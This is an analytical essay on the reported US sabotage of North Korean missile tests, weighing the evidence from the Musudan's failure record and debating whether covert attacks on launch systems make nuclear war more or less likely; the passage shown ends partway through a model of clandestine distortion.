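# The reported US sabotage of North Korean missile tests, and what it suggests about AI and nuclear deterrence

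## What the New York Times reported in March 2017

In March 2017 the New York Times published *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program*, by David Sanger and William Broad. It reported that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up its cyber and electronic strikes on North Korean missiles, in the hope of wrecking test launches in their opening seconds. Soon after the order, many of the North's military rockets began to explode, veer off course, break apart in the air or drop into the sea.

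Sanger and Broad had officials and documents to support their claim that the United States was attacking the programme. They had weaker evidence that the attacks brought missiles down. They relied on the timing of the failures and wrote that "by most accounts" the American effort had made the failures worse. Supporters of the attacks told them that sabotage had delayed by several years North Korea's ability to threaten American cities. Sceptics pointed instead to bad manufacturing, disgruntled insiders and incompetence.

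Waxman (2017), in *Cyber-Ops and North Korean Missile Systems*, a legal commentary published within days of the Times report, noted that Washington was not acknowledging the operations and that factual details were lacking. Task & Purpose's *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea's Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?* reported that when CBS News asked President Trump about sabotage that spring, he answered "I'd rather not discuss it" and added that perhaps the missiles were just not very good.

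### Left of launch, and what a deterrent needs

Missile-defence planners picture an attack as a timeline that runs from left to right through preparation, lift-off, flight and impact. Interceptor rockets strike a missile after launch. "Left of launch" covers attacks on a missile before it leaves the ground or just as it lifts off. Such attacks were made before the phrase existed. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense* recounts that Allied forces in the Second World War destroyed German V-1 flying bombs on their launchers in Belgium.

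The 2017 story described non-kinetic methods, such as malware, jamming and lasers, rather than kinetic attacks such as bombing a launcher. The Daily Beast's *Revealed* explained that their appeal is the doubt they create. Unlike the victim of an air strike, who can see what happened and work out who did it, the victim of malware may wonder whether a part simply broke. Malware can also sit unnoticed in a missile's command system for months or years until a set time or event triggers it. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) says the country whose launch then fails "may never know" whether to blame a design flaw, an ordinary malfunction or an enemy. Outsiders trying to explain a failed launch have the same difficulty and less evidence.

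A country keeps a nuclear deterrent so that enemies will hold back for fear of retaliation. For that to work, enough weapons must survive an enemy's first attack, and leaders must still be able to order their use, which strategists call a second-strike capability. An enemy that could destroy or disable every weapon beforehand, in a disarming first strike, would have little to fear. This is why nuclear states put missiles on submarines and trucks and in tunnels.

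The Kim family wanted the bomb as what the New York Times called its "ultimate survival strategy", a guarantee against South Korea, the United States and even abandonment by China. In 2014, North Korea had not yet shown that it had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), one with a range above 5,500 km, that could carry a warhead to an American city. Obama reportedly ordered sabotage aimed at the development of such a missile. Sabotaging tests may keep a country from acquiring a weapon or make it doubt the one it has, but disabling a finished arsenal in a crisis is a different task because the attacker has to reach all of it at once.

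### From tampered parts to Obama's order

For years, few of North Korea's new missiles failed in flight. They were copies of Soviet designs, and Russian rocket scientists had gone to the North looking for jobs after the Soviet collapse. President George W. Bush responded in late 2002 by announcing interceptors for Alaska and California. According to the New York Times, he also accelerated programmes to infiltrate the supply chain for North Korean missile parts and plant defects in them, a technique the United States also used against Iran for years.

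Sanger and Broad gave the claim about doctored parts one sentence, with no named source and no example. If it is right, sabotage of the missiles began long before Obama, and he ordered an escalation. It would also mean that a missile could fail because of American tampering without any hacking on launch day.

In October 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton signed a secret cable, later released by WikiLeaks, warning that North Korea's next goal "may be to develop a mobile ICBM". The worry was the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile small enough to hide in a cave and move by truck. Such a missile is hard to find and therefore hard to destroy, as a second-strike weapon must be. In 2010, North Korea paraded one of its new missiles, the intermediate-range Musudan.

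In February 2013 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb of roughly Hiroshima size, and days later the Pentagon announced more interceptors. Sanger and Broad next describe General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presenting a policy paper that added "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack" to the traditional defences. Dempsey signed that paper on 5 December 2013, almost ten months after the test, according to Weiss (2014) in *Seeing 2020*, a military journal article. The Times account reads as if all this happened within weeks.

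Dempsey wanted the armed forces to prevent attacks by "killing the archer" instead of shooting down arrows, and asked for a "special focus" on several gaps, including non-kinetic capabilities. Weiss thought these capabilities were especially promising because cyber and electronic attacks have more to exploit as an enemy's missiles grow more sophisticated, and cost much less than interceptors. Dempsey did not name North Korea in connection with these ideas, though the New York Times noted that a map in his paper showed a North Korean missile heading for the United States.

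Obama's decision came in early 2014. According to the newspaper, he held meetings on whether a crash programme could slow the North's progress towards an ICBM, and pressed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to do everything they could. Officials took this as encouragement to try untested technologies. No published order backs the account. Sanger and Broad also put "his defense secretary, Ash Carter" in those meetings, but Chuck Hagel held the post in 2014. Either Carter attended in another role or some of the meetings took place later than the story implies. The discrepancy doesn't discredit the report, but it is a reason to be cautious about its sequence of events.

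### Why interceptors were not enough

The motive is the best documented part of the story. The New York Times reported that the United States had spent $300 billion on antimissile systems since the Eisenhower era. The interceptors in Alaska and California, which are meant to hit warheads in flight, had still failed 56% of their flight tests under near-perfect conditions. A defender can fire several interceptors at each warhead, but at that failure rate, four shots would still let about one warhead in ten through (0.56 to the fourth power is 0.098), assuming the misses are unrelated. A design fault common to all four interceptors would make that share higher.

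The heads of the Navy and the Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, made a similar complaint to Hagel in a memo of 5 November 2014. USNI News (2015), which obtained a copy, reported that they called the existing strategy "acquisition-based" and "unsustainable". They were concerned mainly with regional defences, where commanders kept asking for more ships and batteries than the services could supply. Requests for missile-defence ships rose from about 44 a year in 2012 to 2014 to 77 for 2016. The chiefs wanted a cheaper long-term approach "incorporating 'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense" (quoted in Karako, *The Missile Defeat Review in Context*).

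Admiral William Gortney, who had taken part in the talks behind the memo, told a House subcommittee in March 2015 that the United States was putting too much emphasis on being a "catcher". He wanted ways to keep enemy missiles "on the rails". Hagel was less alarmed, and replied that a review had found the policy sound, though an earlier study needed updating, according to Reuters' *Pentagon plans hard look at missile* (2015).

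The memo cannot have prompted Obama's reported decision, which came months earlier. The chiefs wrote about left-of-launch methods as something the country still had to adopt. That would make sense if the operation against North Korea was small, or if it was too secret to mention in such a memo.

It is hard to say when the phrase "left of launch" became public, because the open record is firm only from the end of 2014. According to the New York Times, the Pentagon began to unveil a "left of launch" programme in 2013, and officials and the contractor Raytheon were soon talking openly about the technologies. The passages that Weiss quotes from Dempsey's paper do not contain the phrase, but Weiss uses it himself in an article dated 30 December 2014. The chiefs had used it eight weeks earlier, in a memo that reached the press only later. Inside Defense reported that at a House hearing on 14 April,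 apparently in 2016, Representative Mike Coffman still had to ask Gortney what it meant. Specialists had probably used the term for some time before politicians noticed it.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2017 credited a programme called Nimble Fire with expanding its potential for "electronic attack" and "offensive cyber operations", according to Task & Purpose. In May 2017 the Pentagon completed a policy document on left-of-launch capability, which a lawsuit later made public. The document argued that such operations would be legal before a war had started, against an "imminent missile attack", and that some non-kinetic options would fall short of a use of force under the UN Charter. The unclassified part names no adversary, and officials redacted nearly all of a classified annex, leaving a reference to a "Special Program for Missile Defeat". The Daily Beast, which published the story,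 called it apparently the first official confirmation that the United States reserves the right to plant malware in enemy missile networks. The document confirms a policy, but nobody in government has said on the record that an American attack hit a particular North Korean missile.

### What the reporters had and what they held back

Sanger described the investigation in the New York Times' *A Eureka Moment for Two Times Reporters*. It began in late spring 2016, when he and Broad noticed how many North Korean launches were ending in the ocean. Sanger had already written a book on the cyberattack against Iran, and the two suspected sabotage. Broad then collected an inch-and-a-half-thick pile of Pentagon testimony and contractors' documents about left of launch, and over eight months they interviewed officials from the Obama and Trump administrations.

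The Times reporters started from the failures and looked for a cause. Reporters often find stories this way, but it is a risky method for testing whether a story is true. Sanger acknowledged that although they found "plenty of evidence" that North Korea was a target, the hard problem was determining whether the attacks had caused the failures. He wrote that they had "some theories" about how the attacks worked.

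The newspaper did not publish those theories in full. After talks with the office of the director of national intelligence and with Trump's national security team, it agreed to withhold details that might help North Korea defeat the attacks. The reporters asked for official comment and got none. The decision to withhold details is easy to defend, but outsiders can't compare the claim with the flight record without knowing which launches the Americans attacked, or which part of the missile.

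The New York Times concluded that the United States still had no effective way to stop North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, which were far more resilient than many experts had thought. By its count, the Musudan missile had failed in 88% of its flight tests, but the North had also successfully launched three medium-range rockets in the previous eight months. Trump could escalate the cyber effort, the newspaper said, but there was no guarantee that this would work. It also reported warnings that Russia and China might feel free to copy the effort.

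### The comparison with Stuxnet

Sanger and Broad compared the operation with Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In a talk, Carnegie Council's *The Perfect Weapon* (2019), Sanger explained how that attack worked. The plant's centrifuges spin at supersonic speed under the control of small industrial computers. The malware altered the data in those computers so that the centrifuges sped up and slowed down until they broke. It acted only where it found 164 machines connected together, because that was how the Iranians grouped their centrifuges. The Americans had rehearsed the attack on a model of the plant in Tennessee, with centrifuges that Libya had given up. Iranian engineers spent two years looking for bad parts and workmanship before the code escaped onto the internet in 2010 and exposed the attack.

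Natanz was an easier target than North Korea's missiles. The plant stayed in one place and ran continuously, so the attackers could strike, see what happened and strike again. North Korea fires missiles from several sites and moves them on mobile launchers to confuse its enemies, and the New York Times stressed that timing is critical. An attacker has to get malware into the right equipment beforehand, or have a jammer within reach at the right moment, and then has a few minutes at most to act before having to wait for the next test. The newspaper described no rehearsal like the one in Tennessee, though that may be among the details it left out.

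Stuxnet stopped working once the Iranians understood it. Sanger told the Carnegie Council audience that Kim Jong Un, too, eventually figured out what was going on and switched to a different missile technology. The 2017 article mentioned only widespread reports that Kim had ordered an investigation into possible American sabotage. Sanger gave no source in the talk for his stronger claim.

### A second account

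*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), a policy paper from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the operation more specifically than the newspaper story did. It says the Obama administration targeted North Korea's "command, control, telemetry and guidance systems" around test launches. Command and control systems carry the order to fire, guidance steers the missile, and telemetry is the stream of readings that the missile radios back to its engineers. Losing telemetry would not necessarily bring a missile down, but the engineers would learn much less from the flight than they had hoped.

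The political scientists Valeriano and Jensen cite *Fear*, Bob Woodward's 2018 book about the Trump White House, for this account. O'Donnell, in *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed*, quotes the same passage and Woodward's verdict on the attacks: "their success rate was mixed." Woodward relied on unnamed insiders, as the newspaper largely did, and may have spoken to some of the same people, so his book gives the 2017 report some support but is not clearly independent of it. Valeriano and Jensen also judge that the operations avoided escalation but failed to halt North Korea's weapons development.

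O'Donnell also argued that if the Pentagon gets "mixed" results against North Korea, it may do worse against China, whose missiles are more sophisticated. That is plausible if China also has better network security. But it conflicts with Weiss's point that sophistication gives an attacker more to work with. A crude rocket with few computers on board may be harder to hack than a modern one.

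## Whether sabotage or bad engineering made the missiles fail

The first argument for sabotage is the timing. Obama reportedly gave his order in early 2014, and by 2016 the Musudan was failing almost every time it flew. The New York Times returned to the subject in April 2017, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*. Seven of the Musudan's eight tests in 2016 had failed, which gives the 88% failure rate.

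Experts told the reporters that 5 to 10% of development flights normally go wrong. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* gives a closer comparison, reporting that the Russians had a 13% failure rate with the same type of missile. The Musudan derives from the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile. Missilery.info's *R-27 submarine ballistic missile (4K10, RSM-25)* lists 429 successes in 492 launches over the missile's career, which is also a failure rate of about 13%.

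Most countries' missiles fail often at first and then improve, but North Korea's seemed to do the reverse. Its missiles of the 1980s and 1990s worked well enough to sell abroad. Timothy McCarthy, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute in California, wrote in 2001 that North Korea's record "appears completely unique in the history of missile development and production", according to the New York Times. If engineers who had rarely failed began failing soon after the US stepped up its attacks, it was reasonable to suspect sabotage.

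### What flew, and when

The timing looks like weaker evidence of sabotage when old and new missiles are counted separately. North Korea launched 19 missiles in 2014, the year of the order, and all succeeded, according to The Asia Business Daily's *76% Success Rate North Missile... Where Did It Get the Technology From?*. These were older types such as the Scud and the Nodong. NTI's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles*, a chart of tests since 2011, also shows that old missiles were very reliable while those still in development were unreliable.

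John Schilling, a technical expert on North Korea's rockets, wrote in 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016) that the Musudan had probably never flown before April 2016. So nobody can compare its record before Obama's order with its record afterwards. Schilling also rejected the idea that earlier North Korean rockets had worked from the start. The first Nodong apparently blew up on the pad, he wrote, and the Taepodong 1 and 2, the Unha space rocket and a new submarine missile all failed on their first flights.

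The first Musudan launch failed on 15 April 2016. Two more failed on 28 April, and a fourth missile blew up at the launch site at the end of May. Of the two fired in June, one broke up about 150 km out and the other flew 400 km on a deliberately steep path. Two launches in October also failed. The US military identified them as Musudans, but North Korea released no pictures and some analysts think they were a different missile. Without the October launches, five of six Musudan tests failed.

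Schilling thought the pace of testing alone could explain much of this. Engineers need months to find out why a rocket failed, and North Korea tried again within two weeks. It had also lengthened the Soviet missile's fuel tanks by two or three metres, and was using its own materials or Soviet hardware at least 40 years old. Schilling had seen rocket engines fail simply because production moved from England to Ireland.

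The June flights support him. 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) noted that the missile in the official photographs had eight grid fins, lattice panels that steady a rocket, around its base. Earlier pictures of the Musudan showed none. If the fins are why it flew farther than its predecessors, an unstable design caused at least some of the spring failures, since adding fins would not fix a problem caused by malware.

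### Whether there was anything to hack

Markus Schiller, a rocket engineer in Munich, and Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, replied to the New York Times within days in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?* (2017). They pointed out that a guidance system can be hacked only if it runs software. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has a guidance system based on Linux, and an attacker who understood the code and could reach it might plant something harmful. The Scud's guidance is mechanical and close to that of the German V-2 of the Second World War, and they thought hacking it was about as feasible as hacking an old jukebox. If North Korea kept the R-27's original guidance in the Musudan, there was probably no code to change.

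They didn't know which guidance system the Musudan carried, but they argued that even a modern one would be out of reach, since the United States probably knew too little about the software and had no way to access it. They also thought it unlikely that Americans could find and tamper with the guidance parts North Korea bought on the black market. That view is hard to reconcile with the report that Washington had been tampering with missile parts since the Bush years.

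Schilling argued in 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017) that a sensible saboteur would attack the factory rather than the missile. A ballistic missile has an air gap, meaning that no network connects it to the outside world. Its only link is a cable to launch control, and that connection ends once the launch begins. In the factory, malware could make a computer-controlled milling machine cut parts slightly wrong, or change a furnace's temperature just enough to produce metal that looks perfect but breaks under load. A saboteur could also target the software that analyses test flights. If it reported misses as hits, the engineers might keep refining a missile that can't hit its target.

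Sabotaging parts or corrupting test analysis would leave few traces that outsiders could see. Faulty parts would mostly break in ground tests. Schilling noted that North Korea displayed a mock-up of an ICBM, the KN-08, in 2012 and had no successful ground test until 2016. He said sabotage would look like this, but he didn't claim that it was the cause. Corrupted test analysis would look from abroad like a string of successes.

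He did not expect a cyberattack to make missiles explode on the launch pad, because software probably doesn't control the parts that can explode, and a wreck in front of the engineers and their cameras would give them too many clues. By this reasoning, most of the Musudan's spring failures were accidents.

The argument about clues is less convincing than the rest. It assumes a patient attacker who cares most about staying hidden, but the New York Times described officials turning to untested technologies in the hope of wrecking launches in their first seconds. Officials in such a hurry might accept an explosion on the pad. They would still need a way to cause one, and Schilling's point about software holds there.

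### Jamming, tampered parts and foreign electronics

The reported methods included jamming as well as hacking, but jamming is a poor explanation for the Musudan's failures. The missile steers by inertial guidance, using onboard instruments that sense its motion, so it doesn't depend on an outside signal that a jammer could block. Cutting off telemetry, the data the missile sends to the ground, wouldn't explain the crashes either. An attacker could exploit a self-destruct system triggered by radio, but the New York Times mentioned no such system.

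Tampered parts are a much better reply, because they need no hacking. Schilling himself told reporters in April 2017 that North Korea's imported parts and supplies would be an easier target. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article reported that even inside US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, where the operation was based, it was nearly impossible to tell whether an American attack had caused any single failure. Tampering would also explain this, since someone who slipped bad parts into a supply chain years earlier may not know which missile received them, while someone who sets off malware on launch day should have some idea whether it ran. But the article also gave a simpler reason, that the wreckage tends to end up in the sea.

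A sabotaged part and a badly made one look the same from outside, which is a problem for this theory. Schilling also argued that a defect subtle enough to pass ground testing would cause only some of the missiles to fail. The Musudan failed nearly every time, which looks more like a design flaw common to all the missiles.

North Korea has used commercial foreign electronics in the control systems of its space rockets, and presumably in its more advanced missiles, so an attacker might also corrupt a component before anyone installs it. An air gap doesn't rule this out. Ken Geers, a NATO cyber specialist, told Business Insider that it was "absolutely not the case" that a computer must be online for someone to hack it. The website cited a Russian operation that got into a NATO network through bugged thumb drives on sale near a base in Kabul. It dated the operation to 1996, before such drives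 were on the market, so the details are unreliable. The general point is sound, though, and Stuxnet illustrates it better. Schilling accepted that the method was possible but thought it required too much luck, since the Americans would have to learn exactly which components North Korea was using, and how, and then get access to them.

The Diplomat's *Failed North Korean Missile Tests* lists similar requirements for sabotage, including spies inside the programme and insight into its supply chain. If any country could meet them, it was probably the United States, but if it had sabotaged the tests, the newest missiles should have been affected most. Jeffrey Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?*, observed that many of them, especially the solid-fuelled ones, were "working just fine". He attributed the failures to North Korea developing many new designs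 at once, some of which were bound to go badly.

The Americans may have had access to the Musudan's suppliers but not to those of the other missiles, as a defender of the sabotage theory could argue. But if the theory can explain both the failures and the successes this way, then neither provides more than a little evidence for it.

### How unlikely were seven failures in eight?

How strongly the failures suggest sabotage depends on how often a new missile would normally fail without it. If each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least seven failures in eight flights is 8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸.

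| Baseline | Failure rate | Chance of at least seven failures in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Development flights in general, upper figure | 10% | less than 1 in a million |
| R-27, whole career | 13% | about 4 in a million |
| R-27, development flights on land | 29% | 0.1% |
| Even odds | 50% | 3.5% |
| Atlas, first seven flights | 71% | 28% |
| Vanguard, first six launches | 83% | 60% |

The 13% baseline, which makes the Musudan's record look almost impossible without sabotage, is the wrong comparison. It covers the R-27's whole career, most of which came after the Soviet navy had adopted the finished missile. During development, Soviet engineers launched the missile 17 times from a stand on land in 1966 and 1967, and five launches failed, according to Missilery.info. Even at that rate, the chance of seven failures in eight launches would be about one in 900.

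The high baselines come from Schilling and also have problems. He wrote that the first Atlas, an early American ICBM, tumbled and exploded, and that four of the next six flights failed. For Vanguard, the rocket meant to launch the first American satellite, he gave five failures in six launches in a 2016 article and seven in eight in a 2017 article. He also wrote that the Titan ICBM destroyed its launch pad on its first two tests, which appears to be a mistake, since Titan's first flights in 1959 went well and the pad explosions came later that year. His examples were also famous disasters, and other early programs did better. The Soviet R-7, the world's first ICBM, failed on its first two flights in 1957 but succeeded on the next four.

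The formula also treats the eight flights as independent, which they probably weren't. If one uncorrected fault brought down all four missiles in April and May, those launches count as a single trial, and the record becomes four failures in five. At the R-27's failure rate during development, the chance of a result at least that bad is about 3%, or 25 times the figure for eight independent flights.

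North Korea was a poor country relaunching a modified 50-year-old design every few weeks, so even without sabotage its failure rate would probably have been closer to Atlas's than to the Soviet navy's, though nobody can say how much closer. Even if North Korea's record would be very unlikely at Soviet failure rates, that would show only that it did worse than the Soviet Union, which we would expect from either bad engineering or sabotage. The flight record therefore adds little to the case for sabotage.

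### The missiles that came next

The April 2017 article began with a missile that had blown up seconds after lift-off that Sunday. It called American sabotage "highly likely" but said nobody knew which missile it was. It turned out to be a new one, the Hwasong-12, on its second flight. *How North Korea May Have Accidentally Crashed A Missile* (Hinchliffe, 2018) reported that the third flight also failed, on 28 April, when the engine gave out soon after launch and the missile came down in the North Korean city of Tokchon. On 14 May a Hwasong-12 flew successfully, climbing above 2,100 km.

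The Hwasong-12 had a different engine from the Musudan's. Many analysts trace the design to the Soviet RD-250, though they disagree about how North Korea got it. A very similar engine powered the Hwasong-14, which made the North's first ICBM flight on 4 July 2017 and flew again on 28 July. Some experts doubted that the Hwasong-14 could carry a real warhead to most American cities. In November North Korea flew a larger missile, the Hwasong-15, with an estimated range that covered the whole continental United States.

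The Musudan has no confirmed flights after 2016 and was missing from the February 2018 parade. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)* still lists it as under development, but North Korea seems to have abandoned it.

Disrupting the tests did not stop North Korea's ICBM programme, although William Perry, a former defence secretary, had called it "a pretty effective way of stopping their ICBM program" early in 2017. It may have delayed the programme, but the dates limit how much of a delay the Musudan's failures can explain. In April 2016 North Korea successfully fired a matched pair of R-27 engines on the ground, apparently as the base of a future ICBM. The Musudan first failed that same month, and the first ICBM flew less than 15 months later. Most of the "several years" of delay that supporters claimed would therefore have to come from earlier, hidden setbacks, such as the slow progress of the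 KN-08, and the public evidence doesn't connect those to sabotage. The Musudan's failures may even have pushed North Korea towards a better engine. Obama often remarked that the North learned from every test, including the failed ones.

Since then North Korea has turned to solid-fuelled missiles, which crews don't have to fuel before launch. Its first solid-fuelled ICBM, the Hwasong-18, flew in April 2023, and 38 North's *Assessing North Korea’s Five-Year Effort* (2026) classed such missiles as operationally deployed. The North launched no ICBMs in 2025, according to 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026), but it unveiled another solid-fuelled model, the Hwasong-20.

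Estimates of the size of North Korea's intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) force vary widely. Jang's *North Korea Could Soon Hold 50 Missiles Capable of Reaching U.S. Cities* reported that in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had "10 or fewer" missiles able to reach the United States and might have 50 by 2035. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) suggested that the agency's figure was too low, perhaps because of a strict standard for what counts as operational. bne IntelliNews' *North Korea fires 10 missiles as Seoul doubles Trump's warhead estimate* cited higher estimates of up to 24 ICBMs, from Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, and up to 48 launchers, from Vann Van Diepen of 38 North. The gap matters for missile defence because the United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and would fire at least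 two at each warhead, so 22 warheads could use them all up.

North Korea's missile programme continues. Satellite images suggest that the country tested another long-range missile engine in November 2026 (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*).

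## Whether sabotaging missiles makes nuclear war less or more likely

The American attacks did not stop North Korea from building an ICBM, and they may not have brought down any Musudans. They could still have changed the risk of nuclear war, because leaders act on what they believe about their weapons. Supporters think sabotage lowers the risk by keeping missiles out of an enemy's hands, or at least by making the enemy unsure of the missiles it has. Critics think secret attacks on nuclear weapons make it easier for two governments to misjudge each other.

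### Buying time and planting doubt

William Perry argued for disrupting tests because a country can't rely on a long-range missile it has never flown successfully. Supporters told the New York Times that the United States had no real alternative, because it had already failed to keep North Korea from learning to make nuclear weapons and could now only hope to stop the North from demonstrating an ICBM.

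The alternatives to sabotage were poor. Late in his presidency, Obama told aides that he would have attacked North Korea's leaders and weapons sites if he had thought it would work. But finding them at any given moment was almost impossible, and a miss could have restarted the Korean War. Sabotage looks restrained by comparison, although a missile sent off course could do damage where it lands.

Sabotage could also make up for a shortage of interceptors. If North Korea reaches the 50 ICBMs that American intelligence thinks possible by 2035, and each carries one warhead, saboteurs would have to disable 28 to leave only the 22 that the interceptors can engage. If two interceptors were fired at each of those 22 warheads and failed 56% of the time, as they have in tests, about seven warheads would still get through (22 × 0.56² ≈ 6.9).

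The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *2019 Missile Defense Review* (2019), which set out the Pentagon's missile-defence policy, argues that an enemy has "strong incentives" for restraint if he is unsure his attack would work and expects an effective American response. David Trachtenberg, then a senior Pentagon official, made the same point in CSIS's *The 2019 Missile Defense Review*. Both were describing missile defence in general. Sabotage might create a deeper doubt about whether the missiles would even leave the ground.

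Kim Jong Un's reported inquiry into American sabotage is the best example. If the reports are right, Kim's officials spent time looking for spies, so the United States gained something whether or not it caused any of the failures. The New York Times also reported that Kim had recently executed senior security officials, but did not say that the inquiry was the reason.

But the inquiry doesn't show that doubt made Kim more cautious. He kept testing and launched his first ICBM the following summer. A leader who fears that half his missiles will fail can also build twice as many.

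### The trouble with a secret advantage

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay worked out the main objection before the Times story appeared. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) examined cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, the sensors, command posts and communications that leaders rely on to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons.

They started from the fact that a country can show off its nuclear weapons without making them much less useful. Most weapons become less useful once an enemy knows about them and can prepare, but knowing about a nuclear missile doesn't help much when a single one that gets through can destroy a city. Even the secretive Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites watch its bases.

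On this theory, showing the weapons helps keep the peace because wars often start when two countries disagree about how a war would go. If both can see that it would be ruinous, they have a strong reason to settle.

By contrast, an attacker who threatens a cyberattack in enough detail to be believed also tells the target what to fix, so attackers have to hide what they can do. Gartzke and Lindsay noted that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

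Suppose the United States has planted malware that would block a North Korean launch, and a crisis begins. The Americans think they can win, so they see no need to back down. They can't reveal their advantage, because North Korea would then try to remove the malware. North Korea still believes it can retaliate, so it expects the Americans to back down. Both sides escalate, and they may be at war before either learns that it misread the other.

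The outcome changes if the target finds the malware. If it can't remove the malware, it may give in, or it may fire its missiles before it loses the chance. If it does remove it, it gets its deterrent back but also learns that its enemy was preparing to disarm it, which could make the crisis worse. Gartzke and Lindsay ranked the United States and North Korea among the most dangerous pairs of countries. They thought the Americans might well be able to break in, and the North Koreans might not notice and might be willing to go to the brink of war.

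The United States seems to have considered something similar in the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on an American programme called Canopy Wing, which reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack so that the Soviets couldn't strike back. Gartzke and Lindsay argued that this would make sense only alongside an attack on the Soviet weapons themselves, since the Soviets would eventually recover from the disruption.

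Their argument is weakest in assuming that the attacker will be confident its sabotage works. American cyber officials reportedly found it almost impossible to tell whether they had caused any single test failure. A president who knew that would have little reason to risk a city on malware working in a war. Lindsay (2019) later wrote that the difficulties of gaining covert control over nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated". The theory also assumes that the target suspects nothing, which hasn't been true of North Korea at least since the Times story, though it may still underestimate how much progress the Americans have made. Gartzke and Lindsay claimed only that such attacks slightly increase a risk that is already tiny.

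### Spoiling a test and stopping a launch

In Good Authority's *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (2017), Gartzke and Lindsay applied their argument to the New York Times story. They saw "some logic" in using sabotage to slow North Korea's build-up, although a country that discovers sabotage might redouble its efforts, reasoning that its enemy must fear those efforts will succeed. They worried most about sabotage meant to stop a real attack.

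This distinction makes sense because when a missile blows up in a test, both governments see that it failed, even if they disagree about why. Malware that stays hidden until a crisis leaves one of them wrong about whether the missiles will work.

In practice, it would be hard to keep sabotage of tests separate from sabotage of deployed missiles. Code meant to spoil tests could stay in the missiles that North Korea later deploys. John Schilling's suggestion of corrupting the software that analyses test flights would be worse. Although it targets the test programme, it would create the gap in knowledge that Gartzke and Lindsay feared, because North Korea would think its missiles were accurate while the Americans knew they weren't. If North Korean engineers found malware, they might not be able to tell whether it was there for spying, spoiling tests or blocking a launch in war.

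In 2019, after reports that the United States had launched cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems, Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal of Chatham House wrote about the attacks on North Korea. They thought it "somewhat irrelevant" whether those attacks had worked or were mainly a bluff, because the belief that such attacks are possible is enough to undermine a country's confidence in its missiles. They worried that in a conflict, the country's leaders might decide to use the missiles before losing them.

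Supporters of sabotage count on this same doubt to make an enemy cautious. Whether it makes a leader cautious or pushes him to fire early probably depends on timing. In peacetime he can wait, investigate and run more tests, but he can't do that if he expects an invasion within days. Still, the "use it or lose it" argument applies better to bombing than to hacking, because a leader who thinks his missiles are already infected gains little by firing them early, unless he believes the attacker has yet to activate the malware.

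North Korea is a worrying case because its strategy already depends on firing early. The Diplomat's 2018 essay *North Korea, US 'Left of Launch' Cyber Capabilities, and Deterrence* explained that North Korea would use shorter-range nuclear missiles against American and allied forces to repel an invasion, and hold back its ICBMs to deter the United States from pressing on. At the time, only Kim could order a nuclear strike. The essay warned that fear of cyberattack might lead him to give commanders that authority in advance. A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike automatically if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't single out cyberattacks, and fear of an air strike on Kim could explain it just as well.

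Amy Zegart, a Stanford specialist in intelligence and cybersecurity, told the New York Times that she understood the urgency but that in 30 years Americans might decide the sabotage had been "a very, very dangerous thing to do". If the United States attacks nuclear launch systems, Russia and China may feel free to attack American ones. Pentagon advisers warned in early 2017 that North Korea must never be able to "hold vital U.S. strike systems at risk". The precedent would matter less if Russia and China intended to attack American systems anyway, and Gartzke and Lindsay expected states to find such attacks nearly irresistible. But it would be awkward for the United States to ask other countries not to attack launch systems if it had done so itself.

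### Once the target expects sabotage

A mathematical model suggests that the value of planting doubt fades. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models sabotage that does no physical damage and only makes a weapons project look less promising than it is. The saboteur aims to persuade the target to give up the project in return for avoiding sanctions.

The target can't directly observe the project's true chance of success, *b*. It sees only a reading, such as test results. The reading equals *b* unless sabotage lowers it to *b*/(1 + γ), where γ measures the strength of the distortion. Success is worth *V* to the target and sanctions impose a loss of *S*, so a target with no reason to suspect sabotage gives up when *b* is below *S*/*V*.

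A target that suspects sabotage corrects its readings upwards. Let *p* be the probability, in its view, that its opponent is no good at sabotage and has left the project alone. It then multiplies each reading by *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + γ). Under sabotage, it gives up only if *b* is below

(*S*/*V*) ÷ [*p*/(1 + γ) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose sanctions cost the target 30% of what success is worth, and sabotage halves the readings (γ = 1). If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. The table shows how its suspicions of sabotage change that.

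| How likely the target thinks it is that a skilled saboteur is at work | Gives up below this true chance, if there is sabotage | Gives up below this true chance, if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |
| Certain | 30% | 15% |

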